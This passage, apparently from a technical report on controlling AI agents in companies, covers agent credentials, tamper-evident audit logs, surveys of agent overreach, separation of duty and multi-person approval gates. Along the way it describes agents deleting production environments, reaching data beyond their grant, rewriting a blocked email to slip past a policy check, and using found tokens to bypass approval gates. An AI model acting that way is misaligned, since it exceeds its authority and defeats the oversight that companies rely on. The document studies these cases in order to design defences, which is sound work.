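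Amazon can reply that its customers never had an unconditional right to use the store, because they agreed to conditions of use that Amazon says unauthorised agents violate. The dispute is then about whether a customer's right to shop at Amazon includes the right to choose who or what shops on their behalf. A credential can't settle that question, but it can help to separate Amazon's objections. Giving an agent its own identity and a limited token would address the complaints about hidden agents and stored passwords, but not the complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. If Amazon still refused such an agent, that would suggest its remaining objection was mostly commercial.

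Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to compare letting platforms block any agent with letting users admit any agent. If the platform can block any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in one, because the platform could shut it out or demand a share of the gains once they have spent the money. If users can admit any agent, developers may invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm from fraud, overloaded systems and exposed data. As a compromise, they propose certification, under which a platform would have to admit a user's agent that meets set standards for authorisation, revocation, security and record-keeping, but could refuse one that doesn't.

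In their simulations, certification wastes less of the potential benefit than either alternative. They chose the simulations' values to illustrate the model, not to estimate the effects in any real dispute. The result also depends on who sets the standard. If Amazon could write the requirements for agents on its own site, certification might leave it with much the same power to exclude them.

### Where the standards stand

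No finished standard covers an agent's identity from registration through delegation to withdrawal. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked for ideas, and Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper gave developers no guidance on implementation. NIST's October design tenets describe more clearly what a good system should do, but they don't define a protocol that two companies' systems could use to recognise each other's agents.

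By April 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, had received a more detailed draft proposal called AIMS. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as a combination of existing standards that gives agents dual-identity credentials and covers their management from creation to retirement. Parts of its security sections were still marked as unfinished. The draft was an individual submission to an IETF working group, and the IETF had not endorsed it.

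## Audit trails and surveys of deployed agents

A token that names both Maya and her agent helps an investigator only if some system records how the agent used it. An audit trail is a record of who did what, for whom, under which grant and with whose approval. Suppose the agent had permission to delete the production environment and did so at 10:14. The contents of the log entry depend on how the agent signed in.

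Under a shared service account:

```json
{ "time": "10:14:07", "account": "deploy-service",
  "action": "delete", "target": "production", "result": "success" }
```

Under Maya's login:

```json
{ "time": "10:14:07", "account": "maya",
  "action": "delete", "target": "production", "result": "success" }
```

With a token that names user and agent:

```json
{ "time": "10:14:07", "user": "maya", "agent": "repair-agent",
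  "action": "delete", "target": "production", "result": "success" }
```

| Can an investigator tell... | Shared account | Maya's login | User and agent named |
|---|---|---|---|
| what disappeared, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| whether a person or an agent sent the command? | No | No | Yes, the repair agent |
| whose task it was? | No | Maya's, unless someone else used her login | Maya's |
| whether her grant covered deletion? | No | No | No |
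| whether a second engineer approved? | No | No | No |
| whether Maya wanted it? | No | No | No |

The entry under Maya's login may be more misleading than the one under the shared account, because it looks complete. An investigator who sees "maya" may conclude that she typed the command, whereas they would know to look further if they saw "deploy-service".

### What a sufficient record holds

Even the entry that names both parties leaves half the questions open. A record that could answer more of them would hold the following.

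| Field | In Maya's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maya's permanent account identifier | Nobody knows whose task it was |
| Agent and version | Repair agent 2.4, with its model and tools | The company can't tell whether its current version has the same fault |
| Grant | The billing repair grant, with its scope and expiry | Her role's permissions look like permissions she delegated |
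| Exact action and target | Delete; the identifier of the production environment | Production looks the same as a test copy |
| Policy decision | Allowed under version 7 of the access rules | A bad rule looks the same as a rule that the system failed to apply |
| Approvers and what they saw | None, or Priya and the text on her screen | Priya may have agreed to something else |
| Result and time | Success, 10:14:07 | Nobody can reconstruct the order of events |

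AIMS, the draft standard for agent identity, sets a lower minimum. A related draft submitted to the IETF lists what AIMS requires: the agent, the person it acts for, the resource or tool, the action and the decision on it, the time, an identifier that links related entries, the agent's risk state, and any later revocation or repair. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum leaves out the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

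*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on information that no relevant log entry contains, the log cannot show whether anyone followed the rule, however many events it holds. For example, a company that requires two engineers to approve a deletion cannot check compliance from a log that has no field for approvers.

Investigators also need records of failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent complied from the start or tried to get around the policy. In Biometric Update, Vuppala recommends recording each refused call in a log that the agent cannot edit and linking the call to the user's original request.

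Who records an approval matters as much as whether it is recorded. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log showed that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window before one email went to a press address. But the firm's policy required a grant from the authorisation server, and the server's complete log held none for that email. The email therefore violated the policy, although the user may well have wanted to send it. Signed approval receipts are meant to address this kind of discrepancy between an agent's record and the server's.

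Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. An agent that repairs billing code probably isn't high-risk, so the requirement wouldn't apply to it.

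### Hash chains and separate custody

A good record is worth little if someone can quietly edit it afterwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, uses a common defence, the hash chain. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on its position i and on the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

Suppose entry 500 records the deletion, and someone changes "repair-agent" to "test-agent". The entry no longer matches h₅₀₀. If the editor recomputes h₅₀₀, entry 501 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on the old h₅₀₀. The editor has to recompute every hash to the end of the log.

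Somebody with full control of the log can rewrite it and recompute the hash chain, and the new chain will pass every internal check. They can also cut off the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The remedy is for the company to regularly send the latest hash to a party that the log's operator doesn't control, since a rewritten log will not reproduce that hash. Entries added since the last hash was sent can still be changed or removed without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording the hashes on a blockchain, because a log kept entirely within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

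### Entries that are false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote to the log, even if it is false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and made the agent's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

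Logs can also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model to send just one, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 were missing rejected replies, for this or one other reason, with no sign of a gap.

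Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked models and people to spot the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A human panel, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

The researchers did much better by keeping a separate record of everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Using fixed rules to compare this record with the log, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a harder test, the harness reported to the model that a failed software test had passed, so the false result also appeared in the record of the model's traffic. The record of processes still contained the real result, which allowed the researchers to detect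 the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

The runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the method works only if the agent cannot bypass the second recorder. But it works far better than careful reading, and companies have hardly used it. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

For a major action such as deleting an environment, Maya's company may already have a second record, because the hosting provider can log the deletion independently. Comparing the provider's log with the agent's would reveal deletions recorded in only one of them, but may not show who made them. In Zhao's example, the mail system shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have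 used the account.

Disproving a claim about agents is also much easier than supporting one. One deletion with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals disproves the claim that a second engineer approves every deletion. Zhao proves that supporting the claim requires independent records that would have shown any violation. The agent's own log can't support it, even if every entry is signed.

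### What a complete log leaves unknown

Even a complete and accurate log would not show what anyone intended. A record of Priya's approval shows that someone using her account pressed a button while certain text was on the screen, but not that she read the text or understood that "production" meant the live servers.

It is just as hard to establish why the agent acted. In a survey published in March by Delinea (2026), a company that sells access controls, 80% of organisations could not always tell why a non-human account had taken a privileged action. It would help if logs recorded the user's instruction and the documents the agent had read. Many logs also contain the model's written reasoning, but like the PocketOS agent's "confession", it may not give the real reasons. Dai and colleagues write that logging an agent's words shows only that the agent produced them, which doesn't establish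 that they are true.

Models that review logs make this mistake too. In the same study, three model reviewers had to mark which of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. They overestimated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. A company would learn more by rerunning the agent many times from the same starting point and changing one input at a time, such as a sentence in a file it had read.

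Rerunning an agent requires a copy of what it read, which may include customers' payment records. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on open agent systems, suggests storing hashes of an action's inputs and outputs instead. An investigator can then check whether the agent used a particular value but can't read an unknown one. Plain hashes also give little protection to short values such as nine-digit US Social Security numbers, because anyone with the log can hash every possibility and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this unless the key leaks.

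*aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content encrypted and erases it after a set period. The hash chain remains valid after the erasure because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the content and the decision, not the encrypted data. The company can still prove that it allowed an action, but may no longer be able to work out why the agent attempted it.

A log also can't reverse anything, and even an undo window like Railway's helps only a company that notices the deletion in time.

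### What companies report

Many companies do take a long time to notice, according to a second survey by Delinea (2026). The survey, published in September, covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Among the IT leaders, 87% reported that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year.

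The press release's headline overstates the finding by saying that these organisations had seen this happen. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of the 87% had confirmed it, or roughly 65% of the sample. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* says the answers covered access that respondents "reported or suspected". The question also covered AI tools in general, so some cases may involve chatbots that employees used carelessly.

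Only 19% of organisations noticed the overreach as it happened, and 55% took at least a day. These figures exclude cases that nobody noticed, so detection is probably worse than they suggest. In 42% of organisations, nothing automatically removed an agent's access when its session ended. Some could revoke a credential immediately but took longer to end an active session, so the agent could keep working in the meantime. Only 36% of the IT leaders could always trace an agent's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it.

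Delinea sells products that address all of these problems, as does Cequence Security, which sponsored a smaller survey of 202 technology and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days.

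ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, has less to gain from alarming results, although it sells AI audit credentials. It polled more than 3,400 professionals about AI systems in general. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. A fifth did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

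Part of the difficulty may come from the products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. Ten gave users detailed records of actions along with the model's reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of incidents, but the agents may have features that aren't documented, and many of them have changed since.

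Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could review, such as file changes and logs, and were much less sure what data the agents used or how the agents made decisions.

### Why the percentages are not failure rates

Delinea's 87% is a share of organisations, not of tasks. If each task independently has a probability p of overreach, an organisation that runs n tasks will have at least one case with probability

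1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each company's agents performed 1,000 tasks a year and overstepped in one of every 500, about 86% of companies would have at least one incident that year. With 100,000 tasks, a rate of one in 50,000 would give the same result. The survey is therefore compatible with agents that almost always stay within bounds, or with agents that overstep constantly at companies that rarely notice.

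Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. In the Cequence survey, 54.5% required and enforced a unique identity for every agent, and 3% reported shared or inherited credentials. The samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Another 32.2% in the Cequence survey required unique identities but did not consistently enforce this, and some of their agents presumably share credentials too.

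Security staff also overestimate their own controls. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege necessary. In October, Delinea (2026) reported a similar pattern among 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders. Of these, 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, but 26% had received the same audit finding in consecutive years.

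These errors can push the reported figures up or down. Staff miss incidents that their logs don't capture, which lowers the figures, while a security team that wants a bigger budget has a reason to count doubtful cases. Outsiders could get a sounder estimate by drawing a random sample of agent actions and checking each one against the grant and the user's request. But this would leave out companies that can't trace their agents' actions, and they may well have the most overreach.

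## How role-based access control can require more than one person

An access control system can block a deletion until a second engineer agrees to it, whereas a good log may reveal the missing agreement only afterwards. Requiring a second person's agreement is an older idea than role-based access control. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it separation of privilege and credits Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command.

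Clark and Wilson applied separation of duty to business records in 1987. They reasoned that a computer can check whether its records agree with each other but usually can't check whether they agree with the world, as Li, Tripunitara and Bizri explain in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. A company can make up for this by dividing a task among several people. In Clark and Wilson's example, buying goods takes four steps: ordering them, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. Somebody who could do all four could pay a friend for goods that never existed.

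### Static and dynamic separation

Ferraiolo and Kuhn connected separation of duty to roles in 1992, and described a static and a dynamic version. Under a static rule, nobody who can initiate payments may also authorise them. An administrator can check this from the list of who holds which role. Under a dynamic rule, one person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment that they initiated, so the system has to record who initiated each payment. Ferraiolo and Kuhn favour the dynamic version when the static one is so rigid that it costs a business more than the fraud it prevents.

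A static rule can also fail when someone's permissions change. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders some goods, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. This is more likely with agents, because short-lived grants can change an agent's permissions several times a day. The company can prevent it by keeping a history of each task, or by clearing a person's unfinished tasks before changing their permissions.

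The RBAC standard also includes a rule called dynamic separation, which only stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can finish the first step, log out, log in with the other role and finish the second. An agent could do this in seconds. The rule usefully limits the power of each session, but it doesn't require a second person.

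### The k-person rule

Li and colleagues give static separation a precise form. Suppose a task needs the permissions P = {p₁, …, pₙ}, and the company wants at least k people to take part, where 1 < k ≤ n. The system satisfies the rule if, for every group of k − 1 users,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ P

In words, no group of fewer than k users may together hold every permission the task needs. The table adapts Li and colleagues' version of the purchasing example.

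| Role | Permission | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Order goods | Carl |
| Quality | Order goods | Bob |
| Warehouse | Confirm that goods arrived | Alice |
| Accounting | Match the invoice | Bob |
| Finance | Authorise payment | Alice |

If the company wants three people to take part in every purchase, this assignment fails, because Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them. The company can prevent this by making some roles mutually exclusive. If nobody may belong to more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, the permissions in those roles must belong to three different people. Alice would then have to leave a role, such as Warehouse, which Carl could take over. The company can also bar members of Finance from the two roles that can order goods, so that nobody can both order and pay.

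These exclusions work only while each role keeps the same permissions. Colantonio, Di Pietro and Ocello (2008), in *An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty*, show how a third role can defeat them. Suppose an administrator creates a "holiday cover" role that can also authorise payments, and gives it to Bob. Bob has broken no exclusion, since the list doesn't mention the new role, but he and Carl can now complete a purchase by themselves. Colantonio and colleagues suggest that managers instead state which business activities conflict, such as creating and approving an invoice, and that software use this to work out which roles conflict. A large company may have hundreds of thousands of permissions and roles but only a few hundred activities.

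Checking whether a system satisfies the k-person rule can be hard. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to demonstrate by naming a group that breaks the rule, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such group exists. The difficulty matters little when k is small. For k = 2, the system only has to examine each user's permissions. With 1,000 users, k = 3 means checking 499,500 pairs, which a computer can do quickly, but k = 6 means checking about 8 trillion groups of five if the computer tries them all.

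Checking whether anyone holds two exclusive roles is always easy. But Li and colleagues also prove that determining whether a set of exclusions enforces the k-person rule is coNP-complete, even in the simplest case of exclusive pairs and k = 2. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that a similar safety problem is coNP-complete in next-generation access control, a newer model based on attributes, so switching to that model doesn't help. For the small values of k that most companies would use, an administrator can avoid the difficulty by checking the k-person rule directly whenever a role or its membership changes.

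Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, the documentation for an identity management product, describes how a company can respond to a conflicting role assignment by requiring an extra approval instead of refusing the assignment.

### Several people approving one action

The k-person rule divides a task among people with different permissions, so k can't exceed n, the number of permissions the task needs. If deleting production takes a single permission, the rule can't require two people to do it. The company could split the task into requesting a deletion and approving it, with a separate permission for each. But if it wants two engineers from the same role to approve, they hold the same permission, and dividing permissions can't show that both have used it.

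Multi-party approval solves this by counting approvals of a particular action. A role determines who may approve, and the deletion runs only after at least k different people from that role have approved it. This is more flexible than the joint principal M ∧ P, which requires Maya and Priya by name. However, the approvers may all look at the same request and miss the same mistake, whereas the clerk who checks the delivery and the one who checks the invoice have different evidence.

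### When an agent counts as a second person

Suppose a company requires each change to have one approval from someone other than its author. Maya prepares a change, her agent approves it, and the system counts them as two parties. Giving the agent its own identity makes the audit trail much better, but it also creates this problem. If the agent had used Maya's login, the system would have rejected the approval because it came from the author's account.

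Rules written for accounts easily have this flaw. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents agents may rely on, requires a document's author and publisher to be different principals. It enforces the rule in the interface that changes a document's status, so nobody can avoid it by using different software. But if the system registers Maya's agent as a separate principal, the agent can publish a document that Maya wrote without breaking the rule.

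The roles can also be reversed, with the agent preparing a change and Maya approving it. The code-hosting service GitHub blocks this for its own coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a person asks Copilot for a pull request (a proposed change to code), that person's approval doesn't count toward the required number. In effect, GitHub treats that person as a co-author.

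In September 2026, GitHub began to let administrators count Copilot's reviews as approvals. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). If a change needs one approval and a developer writes it, Copilot can approve it without a second person looking at it. This may be sensible for a spelling correction, but a company that turns the setting on everywhere no longer has a two-person rule.

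People could cheat in much the same way before agents existed. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes a company where one treasurer must prepare each cheque and a different treasurer must approve it. A treasurer who falls ill may transfer the role to a clerk. Alice, a treasurer, transfers her role to Bob, a clerk. Bob prepares a cheque for her, she takes the role back, and she approves the cheque. The cheque passes the system's check because Alice and Bob are different users and each was a treasurer when they acted, although only one treasurer's authority was involved.

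Wang and colleagues call a system secure if people can't delegate among themselves to complete a task that they couldn't complete as a group without delegation. To enforce this, they record whose authority each step used. If Bob prepares a cheque with Alice's authority, the system counts the preparation as Alice's and refuses her approval. A stricter version also compares the people who carried out the steps. Suppose Priya lends Maya her right to approve, and Maya uses it to approve her own change. The first version allows this because the authority came from two people, but the stricter version refuses it because Maya performed both steps.

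This repair works when an agent borrows Maya's role, but it fails if the company gives the approver role directly to the agent's account. In that case nobody has delegated anything, so the authority appears to come from the agent itself. The system also needs a record of who controls the agent.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Let c(x) be the person who controls account x, so that c(maya) and c(repair-agent) are both Maya. If account i requested an action and S is the set of accounts that approved it, the action may run only if

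|{c(x) : x ∈ S} \ {c(i)}| ≥ k

The system replaces each approving account with the person behind it, removes duplicates and the initiator, and counts the people left. The table compares this count with a count of accounts that excludes only the requesting account.

| Who requests | Who approves | Accounts counted | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya's agent | 1 | 0 |
| Maya's agent | Maya | 1 | 0 |
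| Maya's agent | Priya | 1 | 1 |
| Maya | Priya and Priya's agent | 2 | 1 |
| Maya | Priya and Tom | 2 | 2 |

The formula prevents an agent from adding a vote, but by itself it would let Priya's agent approve in her name while she was asleep. The company should therefore also refuse approvals that come from agents. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, includes part of this rule by requiring that the credentials an agent uses not be sufficient to approve high-risk changes. The company still needs the mapping when only people can approve, because otherwise Maya could approve what her agent requested. It also needs to use signatures to check that Priya's approval came from a key her agent can't use.

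An agent that serves a whole team has no single controller, so its controller must be determined separately for each request. If Maya asks the shared agent to prepare a change, she is the initiator of that change, regardless of who installed the agent. The person who writes the agent's standing instructions could steer it during anyone's request, so the company should not let that person approve the agent's changes either.

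Suppose the company does accept approvals through agents, and Priya tells the same shared agent to approve Maya's change. The formula correctly counts two people, but a planted instruction in that one agent could have produced both the change and the approval. Wang and colleagues' stricter check would not allow this, because the same agent performed both steps.

If Maya's repair agent starts a test agent, the system traces the chain of delegation back to Maya. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes a similar process in which an investigator traces a signed action through a series of delegations to a human principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier so that investigators can distinguish otherwise identical agents. Separate identifiers improve the audit trail but also create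 many more accounts. A thousand copies of Maya's agent should still count as one person, and an agent with no recorded controller should not count at all.

**A manager who controls both approvers.** Suppose Priya and Tom both approve a deletion, and their manager, Lena, can reset their passwords. Lena could have logged in as each of them and given both approvals herself. The formula assigns each account to one person, so it gives a count of two. A more cautious count is the smallest number of people who could have produced all the approvals, which here is one. This applies the k-person rule to control of accounts instead of permissions. Most companies have an administrator who can reset any password, so they would fail a two-person requirement under this count unless a reset also took two people or approvals used a key that no administrator could replace.

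Lena may also have influence without any technical control. If she requests the deletion, Priya and Tom are free to refuse but may not want to. Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, offer a way to write rules about such relationships. Their system stores people, agents and resources as points in a graph, with labelled links between them, and a rule can refuse access when a particular path exists. A company could use three forbidden paths from a would-be approver to a change:

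- `controls⁺ ; requested` excludes anyone whose agent, or whose agent's sub-agent, requested the change.
- `reports-to⁺ ; requested` excludes anyone who works under the person who requested it.
- `reports-to⁺ ; controls⁺ ; requested` excludes anyone who works under the person whose agent requested it.

The plus sign means one or more links in a row, so the second path covers Lena's whole department, not just her direct reports. A company probably shouldn't go further and refuse any two approvers who share a manager at any level, because everyone shares the chief executive and no two people could approve a request together.

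All of this depends on an accurate record of who controls what. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms record a named human owner for each agent's authority, the body that approved it, and the date of its next review. The owner answers for the agent but may not be the person directing it at a given time, so the system needs to record both. Existing records may be poor. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that access reviews in consumer finance found service accounts with permissions that no role justified, because the role system assumed that every user was an employee with a job description. Anyone who can edit the record can also make one person count as two, for example by listing Tom as the controller of Maya's agent, so changes to the record should need as many approvals as the actions it protects.

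### What a second approver costs

Requiring more people makes wrongful approval harder, but it also makes legitimate approval harder to get. If each of n approvers is available with probability p, independently of the others, then at least k of them are available with probability

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls at least k approving accounts, if p is the chance that any one account is compromised.

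Suppose that each of three approvers is independently available 80% of the time. If two must approve, the probability that enough are available is 3(0.8²)(0.2) + 0.8³ = 89.6%. If only one must approve, it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

| Approvals required | Approval is possible | Wrongful approval is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.0001% |
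| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.10% |

With three eligible approvers, requiring two approvals instead of one makes wrongful approval about 100 times less likely, but it raises the chance that too few approvers are available from 0.8% to 10.4%. A company that can't accept such delays should consider adding approvers before it gives up the second approval. Compared with requiring one approval from three eligible people, requiring two from five makes a shortage of approvers slightly less likely and wrongful approval about 30 times less likely.

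The percentages are only illustrations, and the assumption of independence is often false. Approvers may all be away for the same public holiday or company event. One deceptive email may fool several of them, and one agent may have access to several of their logins. Adding a 0.1% chance of an event that compromises all three accounts raises the risk under the 2-of-3 rule from 0.03% to about 0.13%.

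Counting agents as people does more damage. Suppose one of the three approving accounts belongs to an agent that another approver controls. Anyone who takes over that approver's account then has two approvals, so the risk is 1%, more than 30 times the company's estimate.

### When the right people are missing

Rules that each look reasonable can together make a task impossible. Suppose a release has three steps, and the company wants a different person to do each one.

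| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Prepare the release | Maya; Maya's agent |
| Approve it | Priya |
| Run it | Maya; Maya's agent; Priya |

A system that counts accounts would let the agent prepare the release, Priya approve it and Maya run it. No assignment works if the system counts people, because only two are available for the three steps. The company should find this out when it starts counting people, before it needs to release an urgent repair.

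In computer science, the workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether the company can assign an authorised person to every step without breaking any rule. Wang and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so the time needed to solve it may grow exponentially with the size of the workflow. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, explain why this is rarely an obstacle. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of steps, which is usually small even when there are many users. One loan process they cite has 13 steps. Efficient methods also exist for most of the rules that companies use.

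Allowing Tom to run the release makes the workflow possible, but it still fails whenever Priya is away. Bergé and colleagues describe a further test, resiliency, for whether work can continue when a certain number of people are absent. If Maya's company removed each person in turn and checked whether the others could still complete the workflow, it would find that it needs a second approver. It could instead let Priya lend her role to someone while she is on holiday, but Alice and Bob exploited a similar arrangement for sickness cover, so the system would have to use the stricter check.

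Even a resilient workflow will sometimes fail. Suppose that at three in the morning the billing service is charging every customer twice, and no approver answers the phone. The company may want Maya to be able to act alone. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which leaves room for human judgement while discouraging abuse. For emergency access, Maya might have to:

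1. Confirm her identity with a credential that her agent can't use.
2. State what has gone wrong and what she intends to do.
3. Accept a permission that covers only that work and expires after 30 minutes.
4. Explain her actions the next day to someone who didn't take part.

The system would also alert the other engineers as soon as Maya began. This arrangement detects misuse afterwards, which is weaker than preventing it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such methods to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the contents but the owner will see the damage. They warn that on a computer a clever attacker can often repair the damage and erase the traces. The emergency log should therefore be stored where Maya can't change it.

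Emergency access should let Maya stop the billing service or restore yesterday's version, since a colleague can undo either in the morning. Deleting production should still require a second engineer, because it is rarely too urgent to wait for one.

The permission also has to stay with Maya and not pass to her agent, because an agent that could declare an emergency could get around every refusal. In the Kiro case, the engineer's permissions reportedly did pass to the agent. The company should also count how often people use emergency access. If they need it every week, the company probably has too few approvers, which it can fix by training more.

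## Approval of individual agent actions: specifications and products

Requiring two people to approve a deletion protects a company only if both approve the same deletion and nobody can change it before it runs. An approval gate enforces both conditions. It is ordinary software between the agent and the system the action would change, and it holds the action until the required people have approved it.

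In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for designing company agents, the model only proposes actions, and software outside the model authorises and executes them. A gate classes each proposal as authorised, denied or needing approval. It has to enforce these decisions even if the model obeys an instruction planted in a document.

Suppose Maya's company has moved its customers to a new production environment, and she asks her agent to delete the old one. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides, describes four stages that would apply here:

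1. **Intent.** The agent proposes the deletion. The gate replaces "the old environment" with its permanent identifier and freezes the details.
2. **Approval.** The approvers see those details and sign or refuse.
3. **Recheck.** The executor, the system that will carry out the deletion, checks the signatures and confirms that nothing relevant has changed.
4. **Receipt.** The executor deletes the environment and records who approved what and what happened.

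The slides require people to approve one exact effect, not a goal. If Priya approved "clean up after the migration", the agent would choose what to delete after she had agreed. To prevent this, the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete command and runs that saved copy if the approvers agree. The agent can do other work while they decide.

The gate also has to be the only route to the action. If the agent finds another credential that can delete the environment, such as the token the PocketOS agent found, it can bypass the gate. The executor should therefore hold the credential for deletions, and the agent should have no credential that allows them.

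*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two places to enforce a precondition, using an automatic check rather than a person's approval. When the software enforced it by controlling which phase of the task the agent was in, four of 90 runs (4.4%) included an unauthorised action. When the software enforced it at the tool call itself, none of 96 did. A difference this small could be chance, but the case for the second design is stronger because a correct check at the tool call blocks an unauthorised action however the agent reached it.

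### The checks in EP-QUORUM

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) specifies such a gate for several approvers. It extends a draft for single approvals, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026). Both come from the company EMILIA Protocol.

For Maya's deletion, the company might write this policy:

```json
{
  "mode": "threshold",
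  "required": 2,
  "approvers": [
    { "role": "production-approver", "approver": "priya" },
    { "role": "production-approver", "approver": "tom" },
    { "role": "production-approver", "approver": "ines" }
  ],
  "distinct_humans": true,
  "window_sec": 900
}
```

Any two of the three may approve, in any order. At 10:01 the gate computes H, the hash of the frozen action, and sends each approver a separate request. Each request contains H, a hash of the policy, the executor's address, a one-time number and an expiry time. Priya signs at 10:04 with a key on her phone, which first asks for her fingerprint or PIN. Tom signs at 10:09, and Ines doesn't answer. The executor then runs these checks:

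| Check | What must be true | Maya's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The policy has a known mode, a required number and a list of approvers | Two of three |
| Signatures | Every signature matches the approver's registered key | Both match |
| Action hash | Every approver signed the hash of this exact action | Both signed H |
| Roster and role | Every approver appears on the list in the stated role | Priya and Tom do |
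| Distinct people | Nobody fills two places | Two names |
| Initiator | No approver is the initiator | The agent is the initiator |
| Distinct keys | No two approvers share a key | Two keys |
| Threshold | Enough approvers have signed | Two of the required two |
| Order | Approvals follow the list, if the policy requires it | Not required |
| Time window | The gate issued every request within 15 minutes of the first | All at 10:01 |
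| Single use | Nobody has used this approval before | First use |

The last check comes from the base draft, and the others from EP-QUORUM. If any check fails, the executor refuses the deletion. The executor must run the checks itself even if the gate has done so, because the gate might be faulty or compromised. It must also get the policy from a source it already trusts, since otherwise an attacker could attach a policy that requires only one approval. If the policy requires the executor to know whether Tom's key has been revoked, and it can't find out, the result is "indeterminate" and the deletion does not run.

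Four other attempts fail:

| Attempt | Check that fails |
|---|---|
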